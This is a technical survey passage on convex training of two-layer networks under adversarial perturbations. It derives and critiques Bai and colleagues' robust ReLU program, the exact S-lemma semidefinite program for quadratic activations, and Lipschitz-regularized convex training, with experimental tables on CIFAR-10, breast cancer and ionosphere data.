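COALA leaves the language model unchanged, so the convexity guarantees apply only to the small network on top. That network scores answers and doesn't produce a new probability distribution over text, so the comparison with DPO is between different kinds of training. Feng and Pilanci also call the loss from sampling patterns negligible, but the 2024 approximation result they cite guarantees only a logarithmic factor, which is a weaker claim.

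## Does exactness survive adversarial training?

The convex program of the previous section finds the best two-layer network for the clean training inputs. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss at the worst input in a ball around each training point, which puts a maximization inside a problem that is already nonconvex. For ReLU networks, Bai and colleagues derive a convex program whose optimum is an upper bound on the true minimum but does not equal it in general. For quadratic activations and ℓ2 balls, *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) proves that a semidefinite program gives the exact minimum.

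### Activation patterns that hold for every perturbation

The constraints Sₖvₖ ≥ 0 and Sₖwₖ ≥ 0 of the standard program fix each neuron's activation pattern only on the clean training inputs. If an input moves, a neuron may switch on or off, and the program computes its output incorrectly. For example, a neuron with hidden weight −1 is off at the input 1. If the adversary moves this input to −0.5, the neuron outputs 0.5, but a program that keeps the clean pattern still computes 0. Bai and colleagues therefore require each pattern to hold at every point in the uncertainty set.

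Each of these requirements is a robust linear constraint. Let sᵢ be +1 if pattern k is on at xᵢ and −1 if it is off. The constraint for xᵢ is

sᵢ(xᵢ + δ)ᵀvₖ ≥ 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The smallest value of sᵢδᵀvₖ is −ε‖vₖ‖₁, by the definition of the dual norm, so an equivalent finite constraint is

**sᵢxᵢᵀvₖ ≥ ε‖vₖ‖₁.**

Under these constraints no neuron switches inside a training ball, so the network is linear on each ball. Around xᵢ its weight vector is θᵢ, the sum of vₖ − wₖ over all patterns that are on at xᵢ. With labels yᵢ = ±1, the worst margin is yᵢxᵢᵀθᵢ − ε‖θᵢ‖₁, just as for a linear classifier. Putting it into the hinge loss gives the program

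**minimize (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢxᵢᵀθᵢ + ε‖θᵢ‖₁) + β Σₖ (‖vₖ‖₂ + ‖wₖ‖₂)**

**subject to Sₖvₖ ≥ ε‖vₖ‖₁ and Sₖwₖ ≥ ε‖wₖ‖₁ for every pattern k.**

The program is convex because θᵢ is linear in the variables and every norm appears where it preserves convexity. Bai and colleagues derive similar programs for the squared and cross-entropy losses, for other norm balls (with the dual norm in place of ℓ1) and for some convolutional networks with two or three layers.

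### Why the program gives only an upper bound

Theorem 4.1 of Bai and colleagues states that the optimal value of this program is at least that of adversarial training, provided that the network has a neuron for each nonzero block of the solution. The proof uses the formula from the previous section to turn a solution into a network. Because the patterns hold for every perturbation, the program's objective equals this network's true worst-case loss plus its penalty. This network is one candidate for adversarial training, so the optimal value of adversarial training can't be higher.

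The converse fails because adversarial training also allows networks whose neurons switch inside a training ball, and the program excludes them. Suppose the network has no biases and the training inputs are 1 and −1. The constraints are then ±vₖ ≥ ε|vₖ|, so if ε is above 1, only the zero network is feasible. The zero network is also optimal for adversarial training in this case, because both balls contain the input 0, where every network without biases outputs 0.

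The exclusion does matter for the inputs 3 and 0.5, both labelled +1, with ε = 1. The input 0.5 alone forces every weight to zero, so the program's optimum is 1. But the network ReLU(x)/2 has a worst-case hinge loss of 0 on the ball around 3 and 1 on the ball around 0.5, for an average of 0.5. With the penalty included, the true optimum is at most (1 + β)/2.

Without biases, a single training input whose entries are all below ε in absolute value generally forces the whole network to zero. Biases that the adversary cannot change make the program less restrictive, but the hyperplane where a neuron switches on or off still cannot pass through the ball around any training input. More training points or a larger ε leave fewer such hyperplanes. As ε shrinks to zero, the program becomes the exact program for clean data.

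In effect, the program requires every neuron to be stable at every training point, which is the case where dual bounds are exact. The certified defenses of 2018 allow any weights but overestimate the worst loss. Bai and colleagues compute that loss exactly, but only by restricting training to a smaller family of networks.

They also include patterns that arise only after a perturbation, which could bring the total to 2ⁿ. These extra patterns are unnecessary because the zero perturbation belongs to the uncertainty set, so any nonzero vₖ must already have pattern k on the clean inputs. In practice, Bai and colleagues again sample the patterns, and the optimum remains an upper bound.

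### Tests of the ReLU program

On 34 random points in the plane with ε = 0.08, the program's decision boundary separated all the training boxes unless the penalty was too strong. The boundary from training on gradient attacks cut through one box. In a one-dimensional test with random labels, the program did not fit a point whose ball conflicted with those of other points.

The main test used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 numbers each, with ε = 10 (apparently on the scale from 0 to 255). Bai and colleagues sampled 36 patterns, which give at most 72 neurons. They attacked each network with a single gradient step and with 40 smaller steps, starting from the clean image. The hinge loss is flat once the margin exceeds 1, which would leave an attack with no gradient to follow, so they gave the flat part a tiny slope.

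The table shows test accuracy. The first five rows are averages over seven runs from an earlier version of the work, *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021).

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, clean images | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% |
| Convex program, clean images | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% |
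| Backpropagation on one-step attacks | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% |
| Backpropagation on multi-step attacks | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% |
| Convex adversarial program | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% |
| Wong and Kolter's linear dual | 74.05% | not given | 58.65% |
| Gradient SDP | 73.35% | not given | 40.45% |

The convex program for clean images reached a training objective of 0.007, compared with 0.315 for backpropagation. The resulting network had the best clean accuracy but classified almost nothing correctly under attack. Finding the global optimum of the clean problem gave no protection, and here it made the network far more fragile.

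The convex adversarial program reached an objective of 0.651, compared with 0.822 for training on multi-step attacks. This result is strong because the convex program's figure is the exact worst loss on the training points, while an attack can only underestimate that loss. Backpropagation therefore failed to find better networks, even though the convex program searches a restricted family.

Bai and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that the linear and semidefinite relaxations can be extremely loose. This evidence is limited because it comes from one small dataset. They also had to keep the gradient SDP's robustness parameter at 0.04 because training failed at larger values, so weak robust training may explain its 40.45%. The networks in those rows were trained to minimize a provable bound, but the table compares accuracy under attack.

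All these figures are empirical robust accuracies, not certified ones. The program's guarantee covers only the balls around training points. Neurons may switch on or off inside the ball around a test image, so certifying that image requires a separate verifier.

### Quadratic activations

Kuelbs and colleagues replace the ReLU with σ(z) = az² + bz + c, where a = 0.09, b = 0.5 and c = 0.47 make it a least-squares approximation of the ReLU. For hidden weights uⱼ and output weights αⱼ, the network computes

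f(x) = a xᵀAx + b gᵀx + cs,

with A = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, g = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ and s = Σⱼ αⱼ.

The network is a quadratic function of the input, however many neurons it has. The S-lemma gives the exact minimum of such a function over a single ℓ2 ball.

Their training problem is to

minimize L(t₁, …, tₙ) + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|

subject to tᵢ = min { yᵢf(xᵢ + δ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ } and ‖uⱼ‖₂ = 1.

Here tᵢ is the worst margin around training point i, and L is a convex loss that never increases with the margins. Since a larger margin never hurts, the equation for tᵢ can become an inequality, tᵢ ≤ yᵢf(xᵢ + δ) for every δ in the ball. This says that one quadratic inequality, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ρ², implies another. By the S-lemma it holds exactly when some λᵢ ≥ 0 makes the matrix

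**[ yᵢaA + λᵢI, yᵢ(aAxᵢ + ½bg) ; yᵢ(aAxᵢ + ½bg)ᵀ, yᵢf(xᵢ) − tᵢ − λᵢρ² ]**

positive semidefinite. This matrix is linear in A, g, s, tᵢ and λᵢ.

What remains nonconvex is the way A, g and s depend on the individual neurons. Bartan and Pilanci, in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, had already solved this for training on clean data. Adding up αⱼ(uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ over the neurons with positive output weight gives a positive semidefinite matrix

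Z = [ A₊, g₊ ; g₊ᵀ, s₊ ],

and the neurons with negative output weight give a matrix Z′ in the same way, using |αⱼ|. The network depends only on Z − Z′. Because each uⱼ has length 1, the trace of A₊ equals s₊, and the same holds for Z′. The penalty is β(s₊ + s₋), which is also linear. The convex program of Kuelbs and colleagues optimizes over Z, Z′, the margins tᵢ and the multipliers λᵢ, under the trace equations and the semidefinite constraints.

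### How the proof uses the S-lemma

Kuelbs and colleagues prove that the two optimal values are equal by showing that neither can exceed the other. The first half shows that the SDP's optimum is no larger than the training problem's, and it follows the same route as the derivation for ReLU networks:

- The S-lemma turns each worst-margin condition into the semidefinite constraint above.
- With the hidden weights fixed, the problem is convex, and its dual contains a constraint |φ(uⱼ)| ≤ β for each neuron, where φ is a quadratic function whose coefficients depend on the multipliers.
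- Requiring |φ(u)| ≤ β for every unit vector u gives a lower bound that is valid for any choice of hidden weights.
- A version of the S-lemma for the equation ‖u‖₂² = 1 turns this infinite constraint into two semidefinite ones, one for φ(u) ≤ β and one for φ(u) ≥ −β.
- Taking the dual again produces the SDP, with Z and Z′ as the multipliers of those two constraints.

A quadratic activation has no patterns, so two uses of the S-lemma replace the ReLU derivation's separate problem for each pattern.

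The second half of the proof turns a solution of the SDP back into a network. Bartan and Pilanci's decomposition splits any positive semidefinite Z that satisfies the trace equation into at most rank(Z) terms αⱼ(uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ, where every uⱼ has length 1. Each term becomes a neuron, and the resulting network has the same worst margins and penalty as the SDP solution, so the SDP's optimum cannot be below the training problem's either.

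### What the exact result requires

The network needs at least rank Z + rank Z′ neurons, which is never more than 2(d + 1) for inputs with d features. The theorem also covers only two classes and one ℓ2 ball per training point. It doesn't extend to boxes, which the S-lemma cannot handle exactly.

Requiring the hidden weights to have unit length restricts the set of networks. This requirement was harmless for ReLU networks because their weights could be rescaled, but the same rescaling fails here because the three terms of a quadratic activation scale differently. Fixing the length ties the constant term of f to the trace of A, so the program finds the best network only within this family, not among all quadratic networks.

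The largest limitation of this family is that the boundary between the classes is always a single quadratic surface. Kuelbs and colleagues expect this simplicity to prevent overfitting when data are scarce, but prefer ReLU networks when data are plentiful. The SDP also grows quickly, because each training point adds a semidefinite constraint on a matrix with d + 1 rows.

### Tests of the quadratic program

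Kuelbs and colleagues solved the SDP to high precision on two small datasets of breast cancer samples and radar signals from the ionosphere. They compared it with Bartan and Pilanci's program for clean data. The attacks were single gradient steps in the ℓ∞ norm, although training had used ℓ2 balls of radius 1.5 and 1.45.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack size | Standard program | Adversarial program |
|---|---|---|---|
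| Breast cancer | none | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 44.3% | 82.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.9 | 15.0% | 76.4% |
| Ionosphere | none | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Ionosphere | 0.1 | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| Ionosphere | 0.25 | 52.1% | 64.8% |

An ℓ∞ attack that moves all d features by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The breast cancer data have nine features, so an attack of size 0.5 has length 1.5, and larger attacks leave the ball covered in training. Adversarial training therefore shows an advantage on this dataset only at attack sizes where its guarantee would not apply even at a training point. The ionosphere data have 34 features, and the attacks on them reach a length of about 1.46 and stay almost entirely within the training radius.

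For a larger test, they took a standard image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced its last two layers with a two-layer quadratic or ReLU network. They retrained only the new layers. They compared the result with the original network and with one trained by sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

| Network | Training images | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
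|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all | 94.0% | 58.8% | 24.6% | 17.0% |
| SAM | all | 92.8% | 73.2% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Quadratic last layers | 1% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| ReLU last layers | 1% | 93.5% | 58.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| ReLU last layers | all | 92.0% | 81.3% | 52.2% | 40.05% |

The quadratic layers did much better than the ReLU layers when trained on 1% of the images, which suggests that they suit scarce data. The improvement over SAM is weaker evidence, because SAM protects against changes in the weights, not the inputs. A network trained on gradient attacks would have been a more demanding comparison.

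None of the convex guarantees carries over to these networks. Kuelbs and colleagues trained the new layers with Adam. For the ReLU layers, they used 500 sampled patterns and replaced the pattern constraints with penalties, and they report that the remaining violations were negligible. The perturbation balls used in training surrounded the features that enter the last layers, but the attack sizes measure changes to pixels, and a small change to the pixels can change those features a lot.

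The attack may also have been weak. The paper doesn't name it, and the original network kept 17% accuracy at 8/255, where strong gradient attacks usually reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. The 40.05% should therefore not be compared with certified accuracies, or even with accuracies under stronger attacks.

### Guarantees for test inputs

After training, a quadratic network has an advantage over a ReLU network. For any test input, the S-lemma gives the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary through an SDP with only two variables, as long as the network predicts both classes somewhere. This distance has no relaxation gap, so it is the best possible certificate.

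Kuelbs and colleagues computed the distance from correctly classified test examples to the decision boundary for the breast cancer data. The average distance grew as the training radius rose from 0 to about 1.5, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Beyond a radius of about 2.3, balls from opposite classes overlapped so much that the network predicted the majority class everywhere. They report average distances but not certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are safe at a given radius, which the same calculation would give.

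For ReLU networks, a bound on the Lipschitz constant also applies to test inputs. The constant is the smallest L with |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′, so a prediction with |f(x)| > Lρ cannot change sign within an ℓ2 distance of ρ. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) penalize a semidefinite bound on L during training. The full problem is nonconvex, so they start from a trained network and fix its output weights and its activation patterns on the training data. Optimizing the hidden weights is then an SDP, and they alternate between solving it and updating the multipliers in the Lipschitz bound.

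The starting network is always feasible, so the objective never gets worse. Yin and Lesage-Landry point out that earlier convex programs, including the adversarial one for ReLU networks, are not guaranteed to improve on gradient descent. For example, a network trained by gradient descent may have a neuron that switches inside a training ball, which makes the network infeasible for the program of Bai and colleagues. The newer method's guarantee is also limited, because it finds the best network only among those that share the starting network's patterns and output weights.

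They tested networks with 100 hidden neurons on several regression datasets, starting from networks trained in three ways. For eight combinations of dataset and starting method, their networks had the lowest median error on clean data and under gradient attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2. The attacks may again have missed larger errors. The Lipschitz bound limits the error at every test input, but it can be loose around a particular input because it must hold over the whole input space.
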